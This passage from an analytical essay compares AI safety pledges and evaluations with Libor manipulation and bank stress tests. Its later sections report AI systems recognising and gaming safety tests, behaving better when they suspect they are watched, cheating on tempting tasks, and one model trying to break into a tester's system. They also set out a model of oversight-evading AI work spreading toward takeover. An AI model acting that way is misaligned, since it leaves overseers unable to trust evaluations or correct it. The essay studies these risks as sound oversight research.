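which is more than 4 only if h is above two thirds. Over a year, a defection that comes to light after four months pays 3, so the company would have done better to hold back. One that stays hidden for nine months pays 4.25. Prompt reporting can thus make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the rivals' reaction is fast and costly enough.

Delaying or removing evaluators' results weakens this deterrent. A ban on publishing results about internal models weakens it most, because a company that secretly raced ahead would probably do so with unreleased models. A short delay can be useful if the company corrects the problem in the meantime, since its rivals then learn of a defection that is already over. The evaluators' right to disclose that a company removed something also helps, but rivals learn only that information is missing and must guess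 whether it was bad news.

### Developers outside the pledges

No Chinese company signed the accord, and Berkowitz reports that China's industry wasn't having a similar debate in September. Chinese developers are also harder to observe. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Sacks and others argue that if American companies slow down, less scrupulous adversaries will catch up.

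Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. But he replies that companies can use the lead to make AI safer without giving it up entirely.

A simple calculation shows how much time this could add for safety work. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, Chinese developers keep their present pace, and the Americans slow to three quarters of theirs. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month each month, so the lead lasts 32 months. In that time the Americans make 24 months' worth of progress at their old pace, which gives them eight extra months for safety work. If they slow to half speed instead, the lead lasts 16 months and they again gain eight. However they spread the slowdown, they can't gain more time than the lead they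 started with, and gaining that much uses up the whole lead.

This is a problem for Amodei's case. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than that, slowing down within it can't provide the extra time. The calculation may be too pessimistic, though, because it assumes Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, they will also slow down when those models improve more slowly.

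To gain more time than that, American developers would need Chinese ones to slow down as well. Amodei argues that neither side would need to give up much under a speed limit, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent. But he considers a speed limit the hardest agreement to reach. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In a written answer of 3 December, a minister said Britain plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, which includes China (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

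A missing signatory matters less for the accord's four layers of control, because they reduce the danger from each company's own models regardless of who else signs. A slowdown is more fragile, because even one fast developer outside the agreement can end it by catching up. Whether a slowdown holds therefore depends on its length as well as on how many companies take part.

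## Shared measures that rely on honest participation: Libor and AI evaluations

Any safety agreement between AI companies needs a way to compare their models, and most comparisons rely on tests that each developer has to take honestly. For decades, banks depended on a measure of this kind called the London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor), an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow from one another. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to Libor in 2012, according to the Wheatley Review, a British government inquiry.

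### How Libor averaged the banks' reports

Every working day, each bank on a Libor panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes how Libor was calculated from these estimates. Until February 2011, the dollar panel had sixteen banks, and the data company Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the middle eight.

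Suppose the honest banks all report 3.00% and the others report 2.60%.

| Banks that report 2.60% | Average of the middle eight | Average of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 4 | 3.00% | 2.90% |
| 6 | 2.90% | 2.85% |
| 8 | 2.80% | 2.80% |
| 10 | 2.70% | 2.75% |
| 12 | 2.60% | 2.70% |

Four low reports change nothing, because the calculation drops them all. Each one from the fifth to the twelfth lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points, twice as much as it would lower a plain average. With twelve low reports, the calculation drops all four honest ones. Dropping the extremes therefore protects the rate completely against up to four low reports, but leaves it more distorted than a plain average once there are more than eight.

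Real reports vary, so even one bank could move the rate slightly. Suppose the sixteen honest reports run from 2.93% to 3.08% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, which gives a rate of 3.005%. If the highest bank reports 2.60% instead, the calculation drops its false figure. But the bank at 2.96% now falls within the middle eight and the bank at 3.04% falls outside it, so the rate drops by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) to 2.995%. In September 2007, a Barclays employee who prepared its reports said that the bank's traders stood to gain about two million dollars for each basis point.

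### How false reports spread

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) found two kinds of false reporting at Barclays. From 2005 to 2008, employees adjusted the bank's reports to suit its traders. Some traders also asked other banks for help, mostly with Euribor, a similar rate for the euro. Its panel had at least 40 banks, and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest 15% of reports. In March 2007, one Barclays trader asked traders at several other banks for low reports. He later told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

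The second kind began in September 2007, as the financial crisis set in, and needed no secret agreement. Each bank's report was published the same day, and journalists treated a high figure as a sign that a bank was struggling to borrow. When Bloomberg asked why Barclays' figures were the highest on the panel, senior management became concerned, and less senior managers told the staff to lower them, one saying that Barclays should not "stick its head above the parapet".

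On 29 November 2007, Barclays saw an offer of one-month dollars at 5.60%, and the employee responsible for its Libor submission wanted to report 5.50%. That would have been 0.20 percentage points above the next highest bank, and his colleagues expected it to bring bad press. He was overruled, and Barclays reported 5.30%, in line with another bank.

A high report hurt a bank's reputation because it was higher than the others, so an honest report did more damage as other banks reported lower rates. This is strategic complementarity, and it can start a cascade. Suppose some banks always report 2.60%. The rest would rather report their true 3.00%, but they won't report more than 0.10 percentage points above the previous day's rate. With six low banks, the rate is 2.90% and the others can stay honest. With seven, it is 2.85%, so the other nine drop to 2.95%. That lowers the next day's rate, and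 they keep lowering their reports until they reach about 2.87% and the rate settles at about 2.77%. The seventh bank lowers the rate by about 0.13 points, more than the 0.10 points from the first six combined.

Barclays' reports were usually too high to count towards the Libor average. From September 2007 to December 2008, its three-month dollar report was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time. Lowering a report has no effect on the rate if it stays among the top four. But on 17 March 2008, after JP Morgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns, a manager confirmed that Barclays should report exactly what the market was reporting. Its twelve-month figure fell by 0.46 points, from the highest on the panel to one that counted towards the average.

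The FSA's notice establishes how Barclays reacted to the other banks, but not which bank first submitted rates that were too low. It records Barclays' belief that others were doing so, without confirming it. The crisis also affected all the banks at once. Lending for longer than overnight almost stopped, which left every bank with few transactions to guide its estimate and a strong reason to look healthy.

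Barclays shared its suspicions about other banks with regulators several times, and in April 2008 one of its managers told the FSA that Barclays was "part of the pack". An internal FSA audit, summarised in *FSA publishes its internal audit report*, concluded that the regulator should have considered the likelihood that banks were reporting low rates. Its supervisors had been preoccupied with the financial crisis, and contributing to Libor was not a regulated activity. The British Bankers' Association, which ran Libor, reviewed the system in mid-2008 and kept it after the banks expressed confidence in their own reports, so the review relied on the same banks as Libor itself.

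### What replaced Libor

The Wheatley Review proposed ten reforms in 2012 (Parallel Parliament, 2012). Banks would support their reports with transaction data where possible, and Libor would cover fewer currencies and loan periods. Individual reports would become public only after three months. This delay makes it harder for a bank to use its report to look healthy during a crisis, but outsiders also have to wait three months to spot a suspicious one.

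The reforms couldn't bring back the lending between banks that Libor was meant to measure. As that lending declined, the banks' reports depended increasingly on judgement. Regulators eventually moved most contracts to rates calculated from actual overnight transactions, mainly SOFR for the dollar and SONIA for the pound. The last panel of banks reporting dollar Libor stopped in June 2023.

Anyone who wants to move the new rates has to trade at bad prices, whereas submitting a false estimate costs nothing. Basing rates on transactions makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The Barclays trader had also planned to trade this way in March 2007, using the bank's money to push the market down. The new rates are also narrower, because an overnight rate doesn't show what a bank would pay to borrow for three months, which Libor was meant to estimate.

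### Choosing the best score

Comparisons of AI models rely on developers not training on the test questions, not publishing only the best of many results, and running their models under similar conditions. Rankings are easier to distort than Libor was, because a developer with an inflated score can take first place without anyone's help. Rivals that stay honest then fall behind, which gives them a reason to inflate their own scores.

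On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

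Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score is too high by this much on average:

- 0.56 standard deviations for two versions
- 1.54 for ten
- 2.00 for 27

In the researchers' tests, the standard deviation was about 10 points. With errors of that size, a developer with 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points.

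Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their margins also overlap.

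The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty versions in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

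New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If voters prefer one version, it keeps its lead. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it helps developers find their best model. But a version can also win votes because users like its style, even if it is no better at anything else.

In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the Arena leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to win people's votes and did not release. The released version performed much worse. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and Arena updated its policies.

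Private testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When the researchers made Arena data 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model to the same degree.

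Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the dispute. Arena denies favouring large companies and says that any developer can test as many versions as its capacity allows. Such access would make the contest fairer, but it would also let every developer pick its best score.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until they had received 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck but keeps the discarded scores secret. Willison had criticised Arena's first replies for ignoring this problem. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. If a developer tested three identical versions and the scores had errors of 10 points, picking the highest would still add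 about 8 points on average, but readers could see the other two scores and discount the gain.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers can also gain an advantage without trying to. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from 12 public software projects. Many developers train their models on public code, so the models may have seen the solutions, a problem researchers call contamination.

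OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash remembered the benchmark's problems and solutions. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned the models over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original solution or specific details for some problems. Gemini recalled details of both the task and the solution when given only a problem's identification number.

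This is good evidence that the training data for all three models included part of the test, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained. The pattern also looks more like a common cause than a cascade. Three rival developers that trained on the same public material could all defect in the same way without copying one another or intending to cheat.

Flaws in the test increased the advantage a model could gain from contamination. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some required a particular function name not mentioned in the task description. If those 82 problems could be solved only with prior knowledge of the test, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so near the top of the ranking, remembering answers could matter more than programming ability.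 OpenAI has stopped reporting results on this test and for now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

If contamination raised every score by five points, the ranking would stay the same but every score would be wrong. The error matters for safety policies that compare a model's abilities with a fixed threshold. An inflated score on a test of dangerous skills could trigger safeguards too early, and an inflated score on a test of good behaviour could make an unsafe model look acceptable.

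Differences in test conditions can matter even more. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident showed that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions and software, so two companies that report results for the same test can be measuring very different things.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if every developer is honest, a safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models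 easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The company Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also detect when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. A difference in test results between an older model and a newer one can therefore reflect a change in behaviour, a change in the ability to recognise tests, or both.

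Recognising a test can make a model behave better, though it doesn't always. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described models that did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers increased it. Tests would make such models look safer than they are.

OpenAI found the opposite in a study of how AI agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did better when told the test's correct purpose and worse when told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most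 often stated a wrong purpose.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the models were being tested and roughly what the test was about, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

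The example also shows how test awareness can distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer Fable 5.2 without the extra line in the prompt and 7.6 times as often with it, so the size of the difference depended mostly on that line.

Tests could rank different companies' models in the wrong order. Suppose one company's model acts safely in 96% of real cases but only 90% of test cases, while its rival's does so in 93% of real cases and 92% of test cases. The rival's model would rank first on the test, although it is less safe in use. The ranking would be right if both models did worse in the test by the same amount, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this isn't a safe assumption, because the gap differed from model to model.

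Counting how often models mention a test would miss any model that suspects one without writing it down. The AI Security Institute found that newer models are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Training a model not to mention tests could therefore hide its awareness of them without removing it.

### Private questions and independent testers

Keeping test questions private is the most direct remedy for contamination. OpenAI recommends that more organisations write their own questions and keep them private, as it did for GDPval, a test in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Writing and grading such tests takes a lot of work. Keeping the questions private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, and expert checks can miss them. SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws even after three experts had checked each problem.

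A question also stops being fully private once someone uses it. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their models on their own servers can collect every question that Arena users send to those models. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing questions regularly or, if the developer allows it, by running the model on their own computers.

Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent developers from testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. On a test with 500 questions, the score of a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The best score from ten identical versions would be about 2.8 points too high on average. To prevent this, the tester would have to limit the number of attempts or publish every result.

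Independent testers can do both, and they can give every model the same instructions, software and time. They still depend on companies to submit their models, and they can't assume the models will cooperate. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's test system, and the attempt set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some.

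Neither remedy stops a model from recognising a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes making tests more like real use. OpenAI takes earlier conversations with users, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. The model sees real messages instead of an invented scenario, which should make the test harder to recognise. The method can miss problems that arise only in new kinds of use, such as longer tasks that earlier models couldn't perform.

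Outside testers can't easily copy this method, because the companies hold the conversations. They could use public collections of chats, but OpenAI warns that older ones may miss problems that occur in current use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues more broadly that any measure of test awareness needs data from real use to confirm that it works. Comparing companies this way would therefore require each to provide a fair sample of its users' conversations. A company could make itself look safer than its rivals by leaving out the difficult ones, unless embedded evaluators drew the sample.

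## How to test an arrangement against many defections at once

A pledge or a monitoring system can work for years and still fail when several participants stop doing their part at the same time. Bank supervisors try to find such weaknesses in advance with stress tests, which estimate how a system would fare under a specified severe event. These tests have had one famous success and some embarrassing failures, and both can help anyone designing a similar test for AI oversight.

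### The American test of 2009

By early 2009, the US government had put tens of billions of dollars into banks, but investors still didn't know which ones could survive a deeper recession. In February, the Federal Reserve and other supervisors began testing the 19 largest at the same time. These banks held two thirds of the banking system's assets.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the method. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one that followed current forecasts and one with a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its losses under both. For the worse scenario, supervisors suggested loss ranges such as 3–4% on prime mortgages and 21–28% on subprime ones. They checked the banks' estimates against their own benchmarks, adjusted the estimates, and calculated how much common equity each bank would have to add up front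 to stay above a minimum at the end of 2010.

In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion. They would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1920. Nine banks already had enough capital. The other ten were $185 billion short at the end of 2008, but they had since covered $110 billion of this by raising capital, selling assets and earning more than the scenario assumed. They had 30 days to plan how to find the remaining $75 billion and six months to do it, and the Treasury offered to supply any money they couldn't raise privately at first. By November, the ten had added more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2009).

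Supervisors normally keep such findings confidential, but this time they published the results for each bank. In *Stress Testing Banks*, Bernanke (2013) called the test a critical turning point in the crisis because it gave anxious investors credible information about the banks' losses. He chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, so he was judging his own institution's work. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending heavily, so it is hard to say how much confidence the test restored by itself. The Treasury's offer probably mattered too, because investors who learned that a bank was short of capital also knew where it could get more.

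Testing the banks together showed what one common shock would do to all of them. But the supervisors fixed the recession in advance, and their method did not account for how one bank's efforts to save itself could harm the others.

### European banks that passed

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The next test, in July 2011, covered 90 banks, and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably. That October it ran short of funding, and governments had to rescue it and break it up.

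The 2010 test assumed losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, although investors were worried about all of them. Both tests measured capital but didn't check whether a bank would run out of cash, as Dexia did. A pass meant only that a bank could survive the events in the scenario. American supervisors made a similar omission in February 2023, when their main scenario for that year's test assumed that interest rates would fall. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which wasn't due to take the test, failed after rates had risen.

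### Withdrawals in the rules and at Silicon Valley Bank

Separate rules deal with the danger of running out of cash. The main international rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. It specifies what share of each kind of deposit the bank must assume customers will withdraw in that time.

| Kind of deposit | Assumed withdrawals in 30 days |
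|---|---|
| Stable, insured household deposits | 3–5% |
| Other household deposits | 10% or more |
| Uninsured money that businesses need in the account for payroll and similar services | 25% |
| Other uninsured business deposits | 40% |
| Most other deposits from financial firms | 100% |

About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. If these had all belonged to ordinary businesses in the 40% group, the rule's assumed 30-day outflow would have been about 38% of the bank's total deposits. If they had been in the 25% group, it would have been about 24%, roughly what customers asked for on the first day of the run. Over two days, customers tried to withdraw 86%, more than twice the higher figure.

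American regulators had exempted SVB from this rule, so a bank that complied might have survived. SVB's failure still shows how far the assumed rates can be from a modern run. The Basel Committee, which wrote the rule, drew on the crisis that began in 2007, before customers could warn one another on social media and empty their accounts by phone. The percentages also stay the same however many customers have already left, so they leave out the strategic complementarity that drives a run.

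### Data from normal times

More recent data might not solve this problem. In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, Danielsson (2024) argues that banks pursue profit on about 999 days in a thousand. On the remaining day they try to survive, so they stop lending and hoard cash, even at a large loss. Statistics from the 999 days describe banks that are pursuing profit, so they can't be used to predict how banks will act in a crisis or how likely one is.

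On the last day, the first to get out do best. When the investment firm Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively.

The figure of one in a thousand is rough. Danielsson cites data showing that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis every 43 years, or about 15,700 days, so his ratio implies an acute phase of about 16 days. The argument would be the same if it lasted a week or two months. His earlier paper, *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000), made the similar point that market data are a product of how participants behave. Bank Underground's *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020) gives an example from August 2007, when the finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation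 moves" on several days in a row. If the models behind that figure had been right, such moves would practically never have happened.

This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know the probability of a crisis. A stress test doesn't need that probability, because its designers assume that the shock has occurred. But they still have to make assumptions about how people will react, and behaviour on ordinary days is a poor basis for those.

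Good rules can even make the reactions more alike. Danielsson argues that if regulators teach every bank to measure risk in the same way, prudent banks will all sell at the same moment. Bernanke worried that if the Federal Reserve published its test models in full, banks might adopt them in place of their own, creating a "model monoculture" with a single common weakness. AI companies could also come to share a weakness if they all adopted the same monitoring system because their evaluators used it.

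### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, the tester assumes a failure and works backward to find what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, a supervisor would start from the 73rd withdrawal and look for events that could make 48 patient depositors leave together, such as a warning from an adviser they all trust.

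An AI company could assume that its agents have set off more alarms in one day than it can follow up on, then work backward to what could have caused this. It might find that one faulty update, installed on every agent overnight, would be enough.

Working backwards from a failure helps where nobody can estimate probabilities, and it makes people examine events they would otherwise dismiss. But many events can lead to the same failure, and a company that dislikes the exercise can pick one so far-fetched that it has nothing to fix. An outsider should therefore ask for the smallest or most likely event that would cause the failure.

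### Asking firms how they would react to one another

Most stress tests of banks leave out how banks and investors affect each other. The Bank of England (2024) tried to include these effects in an exercise with around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. It gave them a ten-day scenario in which a political crisis shook financial markets and a medium-sized hedge fund collapsed. Each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and what it would do. The Bank of England combined the answers, made the scenario more severe where the firms' reactions would have done so, and asked them to reconsider their responses.

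Comparing the investment firms' answers with the banks' produced the most useful finding. Many investment firms expected to borrow more from banks in an emergency by using government bonds as security. The banks said they would renew almost all existing loans of this kind but would increase lending to fewer than 20% of the participating clients. They had the money, but they worried about which clients might fail next. Each side's plan was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible, which a test of one firm at a time would probably have missed.

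The exercise also traced how trouble would spread. Pension schemes had to put about £16.5 billion into funds that protect them against changes in interest rates. They raised part of it by taking money out of corporate bond funds, which then had to sell about £7 billion of assets, perhaps half of them in sterling. Other firms were selling too, and banks would take on only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds in all, with five banks accounting for 85% of that. When the scenario got worse in the second round, most banks expected to cut the amount they would hold by at least 20%.

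The participants' answers were still hypothetical. The Bank of England warned that managers might be more cautious in a real crisis, which is close to Danielsson's objection. The exercise also ran only two rounds, so further reactions could have followed. Its results soon became outdated. Hedge funds were net lenders in the market for loans against government bonds on the exercise's starting date in October 2023, but became large borrowers during 2024. The Bank of England plans to repeat such exercises, and its *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025) includes one on private markets.

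### A procedure for oversight

The same methods can be adapted to a safety pledge, a team of reviewers or a group of AI agents:

1. List what the arrangement assumes of others. Write down what each participant is supposed to do, what it expects of the rest, and who would notice if it stopped.
2. Choose a common shock, such as a flaw in a model that all the participants use or a rival's sudden lead.
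3. Find the arrangement's breaking point.
4. Add second-round reactions. Work out who would defect in response to the first defections, then who would respond to those, until nobody else leaves.
5. Measure the reserves of staff, money and time that could stop the process, and how fast defections would use them up.
6. Rehearse with the people who would really make the decisions, and don't tell them in advance what the others will do.
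7. Repeat the test when the participants, their models or their incentives change.

Finding the breaking point and adding the reactions are separate steps because far fewer participants may leave at first than are gone by the end.

### Ten signatories

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to limit how fast they develop AI. Each has a tolerance, like the thresholds in Granovetter's model, and leaves once that many others have left. The tolerances are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. The pledge works as long as at least six companies remain, so it fails with the fifth departure.

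If any one company leaves, nobody follows, because every other company tolerates at least one departure. A test that removed the companies one at a time would therefore reveal no problem. The table shows what happens when two leave together.

| Round | The two least steady leave first | The two steadiest leave first |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2 gone | 2 gone |
| 1 | Nobody follows | Both companies with a tolerance of 2 leave: 4 gone |
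| 2 | | Those with 3 and 4 leave: 6 gone |
| 3 | | Those with 5 and 6 leave: 8 gone |
| 4 | | Those with 7 and 8 leave: 10 gone |

If the two least steady companies leave, the departures stop there, because the next least steady has a tolerance of 3. If the two steadiest leave instead, the two least steady are still there and leave in response, and each round of departures leads the next pair to leave. The remaining companies react only to how many have left, so a steady company's departure counts as much as any other.

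The outcome for each of the 45 possible pairs depends only on its steadier member. If that member ranks fifth from the bottom, five companies leave. If it ranks eighth, eight leave, and if it ranks ninth or tenth, all ten do. Seventeen pairs end the pledge entirely, another 22 push it past its breaking point, and it survives only the remaining six. A reverse stress test would reveal this immediately, because it consists of searching for the smallest shock that leaves fewer than six signatories.

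The example also shows that reserves can delay the pledge's failure or prevent it. Suppose the two steadiest companies have left and a government can persuade one company to stay whatever the others do. If it picks one of the two least steady, the rest still leave, but more slowly. The fifth departure comes in the third round instead of the second, and the whole process takes seven rounds instead of four. If each round lasts a month, the pledge fails a month later. If the government can persuade both of the least steady companies to stay, no others leave.

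Acting before the shock is easier still. Raising the tolerance of the two least steady companies from 2 to 3 makes the pledge safe against any two departures. A cheaper safeguard might be enough to raise their tolerance that much, as in the assurance game.

### Attempts to test AI oversight

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model in 2026 that covers part of this problem. It tracks the AI work that goes into building the next generation of AI. Some of this work is uncooperative, meaning that it evades or weakens human oversight and tends to make later systems do the same. The uncooperative share starts at 5%. EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high-risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

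Cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative work at a rate of about 6%, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does. Developers detect and fix part of it, but uncooperative systems find ways to avoid detection. In the central case, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%.

The model's equations show why it stops at 25%. Out of every 100 units of work at that point, 25 reproduce themselves, and the 75 cooperative units accidentally add 0.062 × 75, or about 4.7, which makes 29.7. Developers by then fix only about 19% of these, down from 28% at the start, which leaves about 24. They also discard some of the work they catch, so total output shrinks to about 96, and 24 out of 96 is 25% again.

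The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%:

| Assumption | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Accidental production of uncooperative work | About half as much |
| How well uncooperative work reproduces itself | About 30% less well |
| Effort spent on monitoring | About three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

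In the other direction, making uncooperative work only 3 or 4% better at reproducing itself leads to a complete takeover. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, though most of it isn't. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, 35% of the resulting futures stayed below the 10% line.

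Observed misbehaviour partly predicted which futures would end well. If the rate was no higher than today's when AI did as much of the development work as people, 60% of the futures ended well, compared with 29% if it was higher. But for every safe future there was an unsafe one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe one's, so a good record was evidence of a safe future but not proof.

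The model is incomplete as a stress test. It includes a kind of complementarity, since more uncooperative work leads to better evasion and fewer fixes. But it keeps most rates constant, so it describes slow drift better than many defections at once. When EleutherAI let the rates vary over time, the share of safe futures fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%. The model also assumes that developers always have the capacity to fix what they find, whereas inspections in the earlier examples failed because that capacity ran out. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system, and it is more convincing as a guide to what needs measuring than as a forecast.

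Reid and colleagues' framework helps with the first step of the procedure. It sorts systems of AI agents by how much common authority exists over them. One organisation may control all the agents, several may run their own under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. An organisation that controls every agent can stop them all after a shock, as OpenAI did in July. Under shared rules, an organisation can stop only its own agents and has to find out in advance what the others would do. Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out failures in which the people or companies behind the agents break the agreed rules, so the framework can't be used to predict what would happen to the ten signatories.

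There appears to be no published exercise in which AI companies have worked through what they would do if others broke a shared safety commitment. The closest are role-playing games such as Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and AI companies and can negotiate agreements that later come under strain. Such games can reveal a reaction that nobody had thought of, but the players don't answer to real shareholders or risk losing a real lead. In an exercise like the Bank of England's, the companies themselves would say how they would respond. The six signatories of the White House accord, who have already agreed to meet regularly, could take part in one.

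### Unknown and misstated tolerances

The example of the ten companies assumes that someone knows their tolerances. In practice, a company may not know its own until a rival leaves, and small errors can reverse the result. Suppose one of the two least steady companies actually has a tolerance of 1. If one of the steadiest companies leaves, this company follows, then the other unsteady one, and then the rest, one after another. If each of the two unsteady companies independently has a 10% chance of such an error, a tester who announces that the pledge can survive any single departure has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of being wrong.

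This is a good reason to distrust a single forecast, but the test can still be useful. The organisers can run it many times with different tolerances and see which companies or conditions matter in most runs. They can also aim for a margin, for instance by making sure no company is likely to leave until at least four others have.

Participants may also have reasons to misstate their tolerance. A company that wants to look responsible will claim to be steadier than it is, much as banks reported low borrowing costs for Libor to look healthy. A company that hopes for concessions may threaten to leave early. Organisers can ask every company what it expects the others to do and compare the answers, as the Bank of England did with lenders and borrowers. This reveals incompatible plans, but not a lie that everyone believes.

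Independent evidence is better than participants' own estimates. In 2009, American supervisors had to start from the banks' own loss estimates. By 2013, according to Bernanke, they were using more than 40 models of their own and data on more than 350 million consumer loans. Nobody has comparable data on when AI companies abandon their commitments, because there have been too few cases. Embedded evaluators could at least check whether a company has prepared to leave the arrangement, for example by reserving computing power for a faster schedule.

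### Whether to publish the results

Publishing a weakness that the test finds could make the result no longer accurate and start the cascade the test was meant to prevent. If the two least steady companies learn that the pledge can collapse completely after two departures, they may decide not to wait for the second. Their tolerance then falls to 1, and the departure of one of the steadiest companies is enough to make the other nine leave.

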